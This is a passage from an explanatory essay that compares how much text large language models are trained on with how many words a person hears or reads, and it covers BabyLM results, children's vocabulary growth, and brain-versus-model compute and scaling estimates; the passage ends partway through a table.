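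*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that the average person of college age has encountered about 350 million words. That is close to Frank's total, but it describes an average person rather than an unusually keen reader. By Frank's low estimate for speech, someone who read nothing would have heard only about 24 million words by the same age.

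The upper bound assumes that a person reads during every waking hour:

238 × 60 × 16 × 365 × 80 ≈ 6.7 billion words

At 175 words a minute the result would be 4.9 billion words, and at 300 it would be 8.4 billion. A more realistic total is about 1.3 billion, for an 80-year-old who heard a million words a month throughout life and read for an hour a day for 70 years. The million words a month is a high estimate of the speech around children, applied here to every age, and someone who lives alone may hear far less.

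### How large training corpora are

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The corpus contains web pages, mathematics, computer code, scientific papers and other long documents in many languages. The report doesn't give the share of each or name the datasets.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, or about 71 million English words, and updated the model once per batch. A child who hears a million words a month would take nearly six years to hear that many. All the words the well-read 20-year-old has heard or read would fill fewer than six of these batches, and the whole training run used at least 350,000.

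Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company, trained *LongCat-2.0*, a 2026 model about as large as V4-Pro, on slightly more text, more than 35 trillion tokens according to its model card. Microsoft AI (2026) used 30 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1, and NVIDIA used 25 trillion for Nemotron 3 Super, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*. Other recent corpora are smaller. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from November, reports 17.5 trillion tokens for the main stage of training, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports 17 trillion.

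Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes a training run of just over 30 days on 2,048 GPUs. Seventeen trillion tokens in 30 days is about 6.6 million a second, so every 23 minutes the system processed as much text as a person would in 80 years of reading.

The companies behind the strongest closed models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't publish the size of their training corpora. Some developers that release their models' parameters also withhold the corpus size. For example, *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists it as undisclosed for xAI's Grok-1.

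Outsiders can sometimes estimate a missing figure from the amount of computation. OpenAI gave no token count for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in 2025, but reported 2.1 million hours of training on H100 GPUs. Each of these chips has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, and the model has 5.1 billion active parameters. At 40% utilisation, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

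(2.1 million × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (6 × 5.1 billion) ≈ 10¹⁴ tokens

That is 100 trillion tokens, three times as many as for V4-Pro. This estimate may be far too high, because some of the hours may have gone to later stages of training, and models with few active parameters often use chips less efficiently. But it shows that the largest published corpora may not be the largest in use.

### Growth since GPT-3

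OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020. Frank gives the figure as 500 billion, which is the size of the collection OpenAI drew from. OpenAI trained the model on some parts of that collection, such as Wikipedia, several times, but used less than half of its largest set of web pages.

According to Wikipedia's *List of large language models*, Google DeepMind trained its 2022 model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, 50 times GPT-3's total. The table converts each total to words, at three quarters of a word per token, and divides the result by 6.7 billion words.

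| Model | Year | Training tokens, trillions | Lifetimes of reading 16 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 | 34 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 | 160 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 | 1,700 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | 25 | 2,800 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 30 | 3,400 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 3,700 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 2026 | more than 35 | more than 3,900 |

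Published totals have grown much more slowly since then. *Import AI 417* (Clark, 2025) already listed up to 35 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen models in June 2025. One possible reason is a shortage of good text, a risk that Frank mentioned in 2023. Another is that developers now use more of their computation for later stages of training, which these totals leave out.

### The ratio between model and person

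V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens correspond to 24.75 trillion English words. Dividing by each human total gives:

| Person | Words heard or read | V4-Pro's training text, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-old who hears little speech | 15 million | 1.6 million |
| Ten-year-old who hears a lot | 120 million | 200,000 |
| Well-read 20-year-old | 400 million | 62,000 |
| 80-year-old who hears a lot and reads an hour a day | 1.3 billion | 19,000 |
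| 80 years of reading 16 hours a day | 6.7 billion | 3,700 |

In 2023, Frank compared people with GPT-3 and Chinchilla and put the gap at up to five orders of magnitude for children and at least three for the most literate adults. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens are about 560 times what the well-read 20-year-old has taken in, so the gap for such a reader has grown about 110-fold in six years, entirely because models are now trained on more text.

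### Tokens are not words

Token counts depend on the software that splits the text, so *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, also reports its corpus in words and characters. The project's own software splits the corpus's 92.4 billion words into 131 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token. Software designed mainly for English would split the same text into more tokens.

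Some newer software joins several common words into one token. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens counted this way and calculates that the same text would exceed 15 trillion tokens under any of the other systems it compared. A developer can therefore reduce its token count by a sixth or more without removing any text.

Word length also varies between languages. The Romanian corpus averages 6.6 characters per word, including spaces and punctuation, compared with about 5.5 for English. These differences may change a ratio by tens of percent, and perhaps by a factor of two for a language that the software handles badly, but they hardly matter when the ratio is in the thousands.

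### Repeated passes, code and other languages

Developers often use their best data more than once. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists how often the training run used each dataset. One group of specialised texts and worked examples contains about 607 billion distinct tokens. The developers used these tokens three to six times, which accounts for 2.9 trillion of the roughly 23 trillion training tokens.

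Some databases count repeated text only once. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) uses Epoch AI's definition of dataset size, which includes only unique examples. A model's total in that database can therefore be smaller than the number its developer reports.

Human word totals include repeats. If a child hears the same bedtime story fifty times, every reading counts. The fairest comparison is therefore with the total number of tokens a model processed in training, including repeats. Comparing only distinct text would require removing repeats from both totals, and nobody has good data on how much of what people hear is new.

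A corpus also contains much that an ordinary reader would never see. Code makes up 14.6% of the training tokens for the German and English model, and NVIDIA's corpus for Nemotron 3 Super covers 20 natural languages and 43 programming languages. Most people know one or two languages, so a comparison of how much English text a person and a model take in should leave out code and other languages. DeepSeek doesn't publish how much of V4-Pro's corpus is English prose, but if it were a third of the tokens, that portion would still equal about 1,200 lifetimes of reading.

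### Machine-written text and inner speech

More than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens Arcee used to train Trinity Large came from other language models. Such text can rephrase a web page or turn it into questions and answers, which gives the new model more training on the same material. This text may add few facts that were not already in human writing.

Other developers avoid machine-written text. Microsoft AI chose not to use any text generated by language models in this stage of training and tried to remove such text from the data it collected. The 30 trillion tokens it used still amount to 3,400 lifetimes of reading, so the gap between a model's training text and a person's reading does not depend on machine-written text. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced pages out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models can get worse when they learn from other models'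 output.

Counting inner speech, the words people silently say to themselves, would raise the human total. If the well-read 20-year-old had produced as many words internally as they had heard and read, the ratio would fall from 62,000 to 31,000. But people make these words from what they already know, and some inner speech accompanies reading, so including it would count some words twice. The 33 trillion tokens don't include the long chains of reasoning that models produce in later training, so for consistency the human total should leave out inner speech.

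Other people's speech belongs in the total because children learn language from it. It also comes with tone of voice, gestures and things to look at, which a word count doesn't include. Houghton and colleagues warn that equating a model's tokens with a person's can mislead for this reason. The extra information affects how much a person can learn from each word, but not the number of words.

The next table applies the possible deductions to V4-Pro one after another. The shares are assumptions, chosen to be large.

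| What remains in the count | Words, trillions | Lifetimes of reading 16 hours a day | Multiple of a well-read 20-year-old's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training tokens | 24.75 | 3,700 | 62,000 |
| English prose only, if it is a third | 8.25 | 1,200 | 21,000 |
| Each text once, if the average text appears twice | 4.1 | 620 | 10,000 |
| Human-written text only, if it is half of that | 2.1 | 310 | 5,200 |

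Together the deductions reduce the ratio by a factor of 12, which is close to the tenfold difference between a child who hears 100,000 words a month and one who hears a million. Even after these deductions, V4-Pro's developers trained it on thousands of times as many words as the well-read 20-year-old has encountered.

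## What models learn from as much language as a child hears

Comparing the abilities of DeepSeek's V4-Pro and a ten-year-old can't show which learns more from each word, because the two have received such different amounts of language. To find out, researchers train small models on about as many words as a child hears.

### The BabyLM challenge

Much of the work on training models with as much language as a child hears takes place in the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits the training text to 10 million words in one English track and 100 million in the other. An English-speaking child experiences at most 100 million words by age 12, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025). V4-Pro's corpus is about 250,000 times as large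 as that 100-million-word maximum.

The organisers provide a corpus, though entrants can use their own text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists what the 100-million-word version contained: 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia and 9 million from other conversations.

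In 2025, BabyLM limited entrants to ten passes over their training text, and it kept this limit for 2026. A model in the larger track can therefore process up to a billion words, counting repeats, whereas a child hears most sentences only once. The organisers had argued that people also keep learning from their memories of what they heard. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) object that the organisers gave no justification for this claim.

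The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair differs in one point of grammar, as in "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Other tests cover everyday knowledge, reading comprehension and keeping track of objects that move between boxes. Two more compare models with people. One checks whether human readers slow down at words to which the model gives a low probability, and the other checks whether the model learns words in the same order as children.

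### How close the best entries come to people

Bazin and colleagues collected BLiMP scores from several years of research. The table adds two snapshots of the 2026 leaderboard, one from *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) and one from *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

| Model or people | Words of training text | BLiMP, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75 |
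| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 10 million | 81 |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 100 million | 86 |
| Best English score by 6 May 2026 | about 100 million | 81 |
| Ten high-scoring entries, 8 September 2026 | 10 million | 67 to 73 |
| One person | | about 90 |
| Combined judgement of 20 people | | 96 |

The lower scores in 2026 don't mean that methods have got worse, because the organisers have limited the number of passes, changed the corpus and added tests since 2024. Yang and colleagues also picked the ten entries by their average on nine tests rather than by BLiMP. The human scores are less reliable than they look, because each of the 20 people judged only 335 of the 67,000 pairs.

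Some of the 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta trained on trillions of tokens. BLiMP therefore mostly tests grammar that a model can learn from 100 million words, and it is a poor measure of what a model learns from trillions more. But the 2025 entries scored below both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of comprehension tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

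Progress has been slow at this scale. In 2025, no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new limit. GPT-BERT averaged up to 43.5 points, while the best new entry averaged 39.0. In September 2026, the leading model in the 10-million-word track had 42.25 points and its closest outside rival had 41.80. Qiushi Engine, an AI system that runs its own research projects, developed the leading model. The 2026 average gives less weight to the comparisons with people, so the two years' averages can't be compared. The ten entries in the September 2026 snapshot scored 36 to 41% on everyday physical judgement, where guessing gives 37.5%.

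### Grammar that stays hard

Linguists have long argued about sentences that children rarely hear but still get right. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the main clause's "is", the second one, to the front. A learner who moved the first "is" would produce "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Both rules work for simple sentences, which make up most of what children hear, yet children learn the right one. Noam Chomsky concluded that people are born with constraints on which grammars they consider.

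Models trained on about as many words as a child hears do badly on syntax. Bazin and colleagues report that a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of syntactic constructions and barely beat chance on forming questions. Training on 50 million words did not improve performance on questions. Children reach adult-like syntax by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

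Some researchers have said that language models refute Chomsky's argument, because the models learn grammar without inborn constraints. Bazin and colleagues reply that only models trained on far more language than a child hears learn grammar well. They add that the failure of models trained on less doesn't prove that children need an inborn grammar, since a better learning method might succeed on the same text.

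The failure is also only partial. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 challenge learn a wide variety of constructions, including hard ones. *Mind the Gap* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested sentences like "What did the girl eat?", where the listener has to connect "what" to the missing object of "eat", and found that small models learned these connections only in part.

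### What helps when text is scarce

Much of GPT-BERT's success comes from training on two tasks. It predicts each word from the words before it, as GPT-style models do, and fills in hidden words from the context on both sides, as BERT-style models do. Models trained on the second task do better on grammar tests when data is limited. But a listener can't use words that nobody has said yet, so the gain is hard to interpret as evidence about children.

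Several other methods make training harder or more selective. One 2025 winner hides the words that the model currently finds hardest to predict. Yang and colleagues point out that when nearby words usually reveal a hidden word, a model gains little by using information from earlier in the passage. Qiushi Engine therefore hid more of the nearby clues late in training. Together with a check on what the model had already learned, this raised its average slightly, from 42.02 to 42.25.

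Changing the network's design also helps. In a standard model, each attention unit picks out earlier words and passes on information about them. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) added units that instead pass on how two words relate. Their models did better on BLiMP than standard ones, most clearly on subject–verb agreement and on limits on which words can be moved to form a question. Giving these units a larger share of the network brought no further gain. The team's best model ranked sixth of 55 in the 100-million-word track.

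A third approach is to change the text. Qiushi Engine used shorter restatements of passages to fit more material within the word limit. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, had a large language model summarise the English corpus and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together with a larger network and a vocabulary of single characters, this raised their score by 11 points and put them first in the multilingual track when they submitted. These gains are useful to anyone with little text in a language, but they don't allow a fair comparison with a child, because the summary depends on a model that learned from trillions of words and the limit counts only the words in the summary.

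### Ordering the text from easy to hard

Children hear simple sentences before complicated ones, so many teams have tried training models on text in the same order. This method, called curriculum learning, was again the most popular approach in 2025. Entrants have ranked text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and complexity of sentence structure, but none of these orderings has consistently improved scores.

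Ordering the training text according to the model's own progress has worked better. In one version, the training program estimates how much each piece of text changes the model's predictions and uses those estimates to order the rest of the text. But this may have little in common with how children learn.

The kind of text matters less than one might expect. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) compared training on speech to children with training on Wikipedia in English, French and German. They found that speech to children did not consistently help models learn syntax. In English, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either had the same BLiMP score. Speech to children made up only about 10% of GPT-BERT's training mix. Such speech may have no special value for learning grammar, or its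 value may lie in things a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking and what they are pointing at.

### How fast children's vocabularies grow

In the August 2026 study, Frank compared how learning speeds up as experience accumulates, rather than test scores from a single moment. The data came from standard checklists, about 680 words long in English, on which parents tick the words their child says. They covered 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child had at least three checklists from different ages, so Frank could track how each child's vocabulary grew.

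Frank describes each word as a bucket. Every time the child hears the word, a drop falls in, and the child learns the word when the bucket is full. In the simplest version, an accumulator, all drops are the same size. Frank's version lets them grow or shrink with age:

chance of saying a word = e^(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − δ))

θ = ξ + κ ln(t ÷ 18) + constant

Here δ is the difficulty of the word, θ is the child's ability, ξ is how efficiently the child learns and t is the child's age in months. The exponent κ determines how quickly ability rises. Every month of language counts equally when κ is 1, and later months count for more when it is higher.

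Frank fitted the model separately to five groups of children and got exponents from 10.6 to 13.3. In the fitted distribution, 99.5% of children had an exponent above 1.

### What an exponent of twelve means

An exponent of 12 doesn't mean that children learn twelve times as fast as something with an exponent of 1. In this model, the odds that a child says a given word rise in proportion to age raised to the power κ. Between 18 and 24 months, an exponent of 12 multiplies the odds by

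(24 ÷ 18)¹² ≈ 32

A child with a 9% chance of saying a word at 18 months therefore has a 76% chance of saying it at 24 months. With an exponent of 1, the chance would rise only to 12%. A month of language at 24 months adds about 24 times as much as a month at 18 months ((24 ÷ 18)¹¹ ≈ 24).

The exponent also determines how much longer a child needs to learn harder words. Suppose a child learns one word at 18 months, and another word needs ten times as much evidence. The child would learn the second word at age 15 with equal drops, or at about 22 months with an exponent of 12. When Frank fitted the version with equal drops to real children, it predicted that they would learn the words on the list at ages from 5 months to 21 years, but the real ages all fell within the first three years.

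Parents see children learn new words from fewer repetitions as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

### The same measurement in GPT-2

Frank then trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He measured how surprising each of 609 checklist words was in context as the amount of training grew. A word's surprisal falls along an S-shaped curve, whose steepness can be put on the same scale as κ.

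The result was about 1, both within a single training run and across 180 models that Frank trained on 18 different amounts of text, from half a million words upwards. Each doubling of the text removed about 20% of the remaining avoidable error, however much the model had already read, whereas in children that share grew.

The two measurements used different methods, so Frank also fitted the children's data with the method used for the models. Two of the English groups gave exponents of about 8 and 10, or 13 and 10 after a correction for averaging over many children. The gap between children and models therefore doesn't come from the choice of curve.

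Models also learn words in a different order from children. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* (Fyshe, 2025) contrasts children's first words, such as "mommy", "hi" and "yum yum", with a model's, such as "on", "you" and "his". Models learn the most frequent words first, which are mostly grammatical words that children say much later.

### How far the study goes

The checklists record what parents notice their children saying. They leave out words a child understands but can't yet pronounce, so some of the acceleration may be progress in speaking rather than in understanding words. Frank used speech because parents report it more reliably than they report understanding, and wants to repeat the analysis with direct tests of vocabulary.

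The exponent also depends on the formula's fixed assumption about how gradually a word goes from unknown to known as evidence builds up. If children learn words more suddenly than that, steady accumulation could also produce a high exponent. Children learn words of very different frequency within a couple of years of each other, and they have heard the later ones far fewer times, which is evidence for real acceleration. But the checklist contains words that toddlers typically learn, so it leaves out most of the rare words they don't.

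Frank checked whether older toddlers simply hear more words, but recordings showed no clear change in how many words adults say to children between 8 and 36 months. Removing parts of the word list also hardly changed the exponents. Still, the evidence is a statistical fit, and no experiment changed how the children learned. The study also covers only one small, standard network, which had no pictures, conversation or other experience of the world.

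### One child's view through a head camera

A transcript of what a child hears leaves out what the child sees, such as the ball in view when someone says "ball". In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University published a study in *Science* that tested what a model can learn from words and images together. They used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours.

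The researchers matched each transcribed remark with video frames from the same moment. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the words. Training made the two lists more similar when the frame and words came from the same moment, and less similar when they didn't. The model started with no knowledge of objects or words.

The researchers then gave the model a word and four frames from the child's video. It picked the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the remarks so that words no longer matched the pictures, accuracy fell to about chance. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored about 67% on the same test. On photographs of single objects that the child had never seen, the head-camera model scored only about 35%.

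So a learner can pick up the meanings of some everyday nouns from very little experience by noticing what appears when people say them. But the test used only 22 categories and didn't cover verbs, grammar or speaking. The model was also given transcripts, so it didn't have to find words in a stream of sound.

Bria Long, Frank and colleagues have since collected a much larger set of recordings, BabyView, whose first release has 493 hours. Models trained on it improved with more hours of recordings, but they still did worse than models trained on carefully selected data, especially at vision tasks such as recognising objects. A child's view is full of blurred and partly hidden things, and current methods learn less from it than children do.

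### Explanations for the difference

Researchers have tested sight more directly than any other explanation, but so far adding images has not made models better at language in general. The BabyLM challenge used to have a track with 2.9 million captioned images. No entry beat the organisers' models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 did worse than them. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) confirms that models trained with images tend to do worse on grammar, and that averaging their parameters with those of a text-only model partly repairs this. Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling an object while someone talks about it, and none of these experiments included touch. Children born blind also learn language, so sight can at most make learning faster.

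Children also choose what to attend to, and their interests change between the ages of one and two. The closest tests of this in models use methods that select difficult words or order the text according to the model's progress. These methods often help, but they select from a fixed corpus, while a child can prompt new speech by picking up a toy and waiting for someone to name it.

In 2025 the organisers let entrants use a larger model as a tutor, to test whether teaching helps. The winning team had its model continue stories, and a Llama model graded the continuations for coherence, readability and creativity. The graded model averaged 37.6 points, against 37.3 for the organisers' simpler version, in which the tutor corrected the text. GPT-BERT, with no tutor, scored up to 43.5. Children also seem able to learn a language without much direct teaching. Tsimane children in Bolivia learn theirs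 while hearing very little speech addressed to them, although studies of English-speaking families find that talk addressed to children helps more than talk they overhear.

Frank suggests that the acceleration may come from the brain maturing. Memory, attention and the speed of recognising words all improve over the first three years, so an older child can get more from the same sentence. Another possible explanation is that children learn how to learn. A child who knows the word "cup" and sees a cup next to an unfamiliar object will assume that a new word refers to the unfamiliar object. Nobody has yet built a model that matures in these ways and shown that its exponent rises. Ordering the training text by difficulty doesn't test the idea, because it changes only the model's input.

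Researchers have tried adding single features of human memory to language models. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (Liu and Kim, 2026) gave a GPT-2 model trained on 50 million words of child-directed text a store of specific examples from its training, much as the hippocampus is thought to retain individual events. To predict a word, the program looked up the 16 most similar contexts in the store and gave them a quarter of the weight in the final prediction. On sentences with relative clauses, accuracy rose from 48 to 65% with rare words and from 88 to 89% with common ones. Rare words remained harder, but much of a small model's weakness evidently comes from using its examples poorly rather than from having too few.

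Brasoveanu and colleagues tested a limit on human listeners, the Now-or-Never bottleneck, which makes them compress speech as they hear it. They trained models to predict their own next internal state, which encourages similar compression. These models explained human reading times better and scored higher on five of seven comprehension tasks, but the new attention units helped more with grammar.

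Those units are a mild form of inborn structure, because the researchers built them in before training. Their success shows that the right starting design can reduce the amount of data a model needs, but it doesn't show that children start with the same design or with a grammar. Evolution shaped the infant brain over a very long time, and no experiment has isolated what it contributed.

### Fast learning within a prompt

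If a prompt defines an invented word, a large model can use the word correctly in its next sentence, without any change to its parameters. This looks much more like the child with the ibex. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

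The BabyLM organisers wanted to replace part of their testing with simple prompts, but found that small models trained on so little text don't reliably learn from prompts. They point to research on the circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. These circuits develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, while ten passes through the 100-million-word corpus come to about 1.3 billion tokens.

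Once a model has learned to recall text, it can surpass people at it. Oh and Linzen note that a large model can retrieve a word exactly after thousands of intervening words, and can memorise some training examples after seeing them only a few times. Models can also use information in the prompt more flexibly than information learned in training. Liu and Kim cite experiments in which models trained on statements of a relation in one direction failed to answer questions about the reverse, but succeeded when the same statements were in the prompt.

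A model looks at least as efficient as a person if we count only the text in its prompt, but thousands of times less efficient if we count all its training text. Both comparisons are valid. A preschooler who learns the word "ibex" in a day also relies on years of earlier language, though far less of it than the model needed.

Models may not need large-scale training to learn new words from a few examples. Wang, Jiang, Linzen and Lake reported in 2025 that they had trained small models on many short exercises, using about as much child-directed text as a child hears. In each exercise, the model saw a few sentences containing an unfamiliar word and had to produce another sentence that used it. The trained models learned new words from a few examples about as well as a language model trained on orders of magnitude more text. This is a narrow skill, and it is still unknown whether similar exercises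 could teach a small model to learn grammar or facts as quickly.

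## The brain described as parameters, data and training compute

A preschooler learns words from far less language than a model needs, possibly because the brain is a larger network. Larger networks usually learn more from the same text, and the brain has at least 60 times as many synapses as DeepSeek's V4-Pro has parameters. To check this explanation, researchers describe the brain as they would a training run, by its number of parameters, amount of data and total computation. Some have also used these figures to forecast when AI would match human abilities.

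### Synapses as parameters

A synapse is similar to a parameter in that both determine how strongly one unit affects another, and both change with learning. Neurons have other adjustable properties, such as the voltage at which they fire, but even counting five of these per neuron would add almost nothing to the brain's parameter count, because each neuron has thousands of synapses.

A synapse probably stores 2 to 5 bits, while a parameter usually takes up 16 during training. Engineers can often round a finished model's parameters to 4 bits with little loss of quality, so this difference matters less than it seems to. Some changes to a synapse fade within seconds and others last for years, so it may take several numbers to describe one synapse. The brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones, whereas a model usually keeps the same connections throughout training.

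Parameter reuse is a bigger problem. A language model applies the same parameters to every token, and convolutional networks such as AlexNet apply the same parameters across a picture. A synapse stays where it is, so each patch of the visual cortex needs its own copy of much the same circuit. Zheng and Meister point out that a change to one gene can alter the same connection at thousands of places in the retina, and that dopamine, a signalling chemical, can adjust the retina's electrical junctions everywhere within minutes. Connections that always change together act like a single parameter. The brain therefore probably has fewer than 10¹⁴ independent parameters, but nobody knows how many fewer.

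Equating synapses with parameters also gives inconsistent results for individual abilities. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, tried it in 2022, assuming 16 billion neurons in the cortex with 1,000 synapses each. Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two best known for language, take up about 6% of the cortex, or roughly a trillion synapses, though Millidge's own figure was 400 to 700 billion. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of the time, had a similar number of parameters, 540 billion. The auditory cortex takes up about 7% of the cortex, or just over a trillion synapses, but OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper transcribes nearly as well as people do with about 1.5 billion parameters, some 700 times fewer.

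Neither comparison is exact, because the auditory cortex also locates sounds and recognises voices, and people use many more than two brain areas to understand a sentence. But if the conversion is nearly right for language and wrong by a factor of hundreds for hearing, it can't show how large a model must be to match a whole brain.

### A lifetime of computation

Computation is easier to compare. A billion seconds is about 32 years, nights included. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain's total by that age is:

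10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

By the usual rule, V4-Pro's training took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times as much arithmetic as a human brain does in 32 years. GPT-3's training took about as much as a brain does in ten years. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table also shows the results for both ends of Carlsmith's main range.

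| Training run | FLOP | Brain lifetimes, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | At 10¹³ FLOP/s | At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 | 30 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10²⁵ | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Most 2026 Claude models, upper limit | 10²⁶ | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 50,000 | 5 |

Training compute totals for closed models are less certain because developers often publish too little to calculate them directly. To find large models, Epoch AI's *models over 1e25 flop* looked for benchmark scores as high as those of models known to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

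The limit for Claude models comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. McCandlish said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate how much computation these models took, and that many took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP (reported by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes on the forum LessWrong, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov revised this to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, or 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nesov also noted that McCandlish said "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

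### Balancing parameters and data

Until 2022, developers mostly made their models larger without adding much text. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this practice to a 2020 study that based its advice on the early part of many training runs, which made large models with short training look better than they were.

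Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In some experiments they fixed the model's size and varied the amount of text, and in others they fixed the computation and varied the size. They found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with as much computation as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla did better than both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

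A formula describes the trade-off. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens,

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The loss is the model's average surprise at the next token. E is the part that no model could remove, the A term is the error from having too few parameters, and the B term is the error from having too little data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with a fixed budget a larger N means a smaller D. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works out the minimum. In experiments, α and β are nearly equal, and in that case the loss is lowest when the two error terms are equal:

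D ÷ N = (B ÷ A)^(1/α)

With α at about 0.35 and B at 2.85 times A, the ratio is 20. The ratio does not depend on the computing budget, so it should be the same for small and large models.

Other researchers have replicated the finding that parameters and tokens should grow together, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites work in which better text lowered the ideal number of tokens per parameter. The scaling rule minimises the loss for a fixed amount of training compute but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so companies now deliberately train them on far more text than the rule requires. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, for example, has 13 billion active parameters and about 2,500 training tokens for each of them.

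V4-Flash and V4-Pro are also sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token. V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter but only 21 per parameter overall. The best ratio of training tokens to active parameters is higher for sparse models than for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* puts it at about three times the ratio for dense models when a model uses an eighth of its parameters per token, and six times when it uses a thirtieth.

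### How many tokens a brain would need

With 10¹⁴ parameters, the original rule gives:

20 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens

A model with 10¹⁴ parameters would need 60 times as much text as V4-Pro's corpus. Training it would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a million times a brain's lifetime total, and would occupy Google's 9,600-chip pod for about 1,000 years at 30% of its 4-bit peak. For the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP, the Chinchilla rule gives only about 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Applying the rule to 10¹⁴ parameters goes well beyond its evidence, since such a model would be about 1,400 times as large as Chinchilla, the largest model Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

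How close a person comes to 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens depends on what counts as a token. Every row of the table except the first assumes 16 waking hours a day for 32 years. Four bits of sensory data count as one token, because a token of English has about four characters and each character contains about one bit. The row for glances assumes four glances a second and 200 tokens per glance, which is roughly the number of patches many image models divide a picture into.

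| What counts as data | Tokens | Share of 2 × 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
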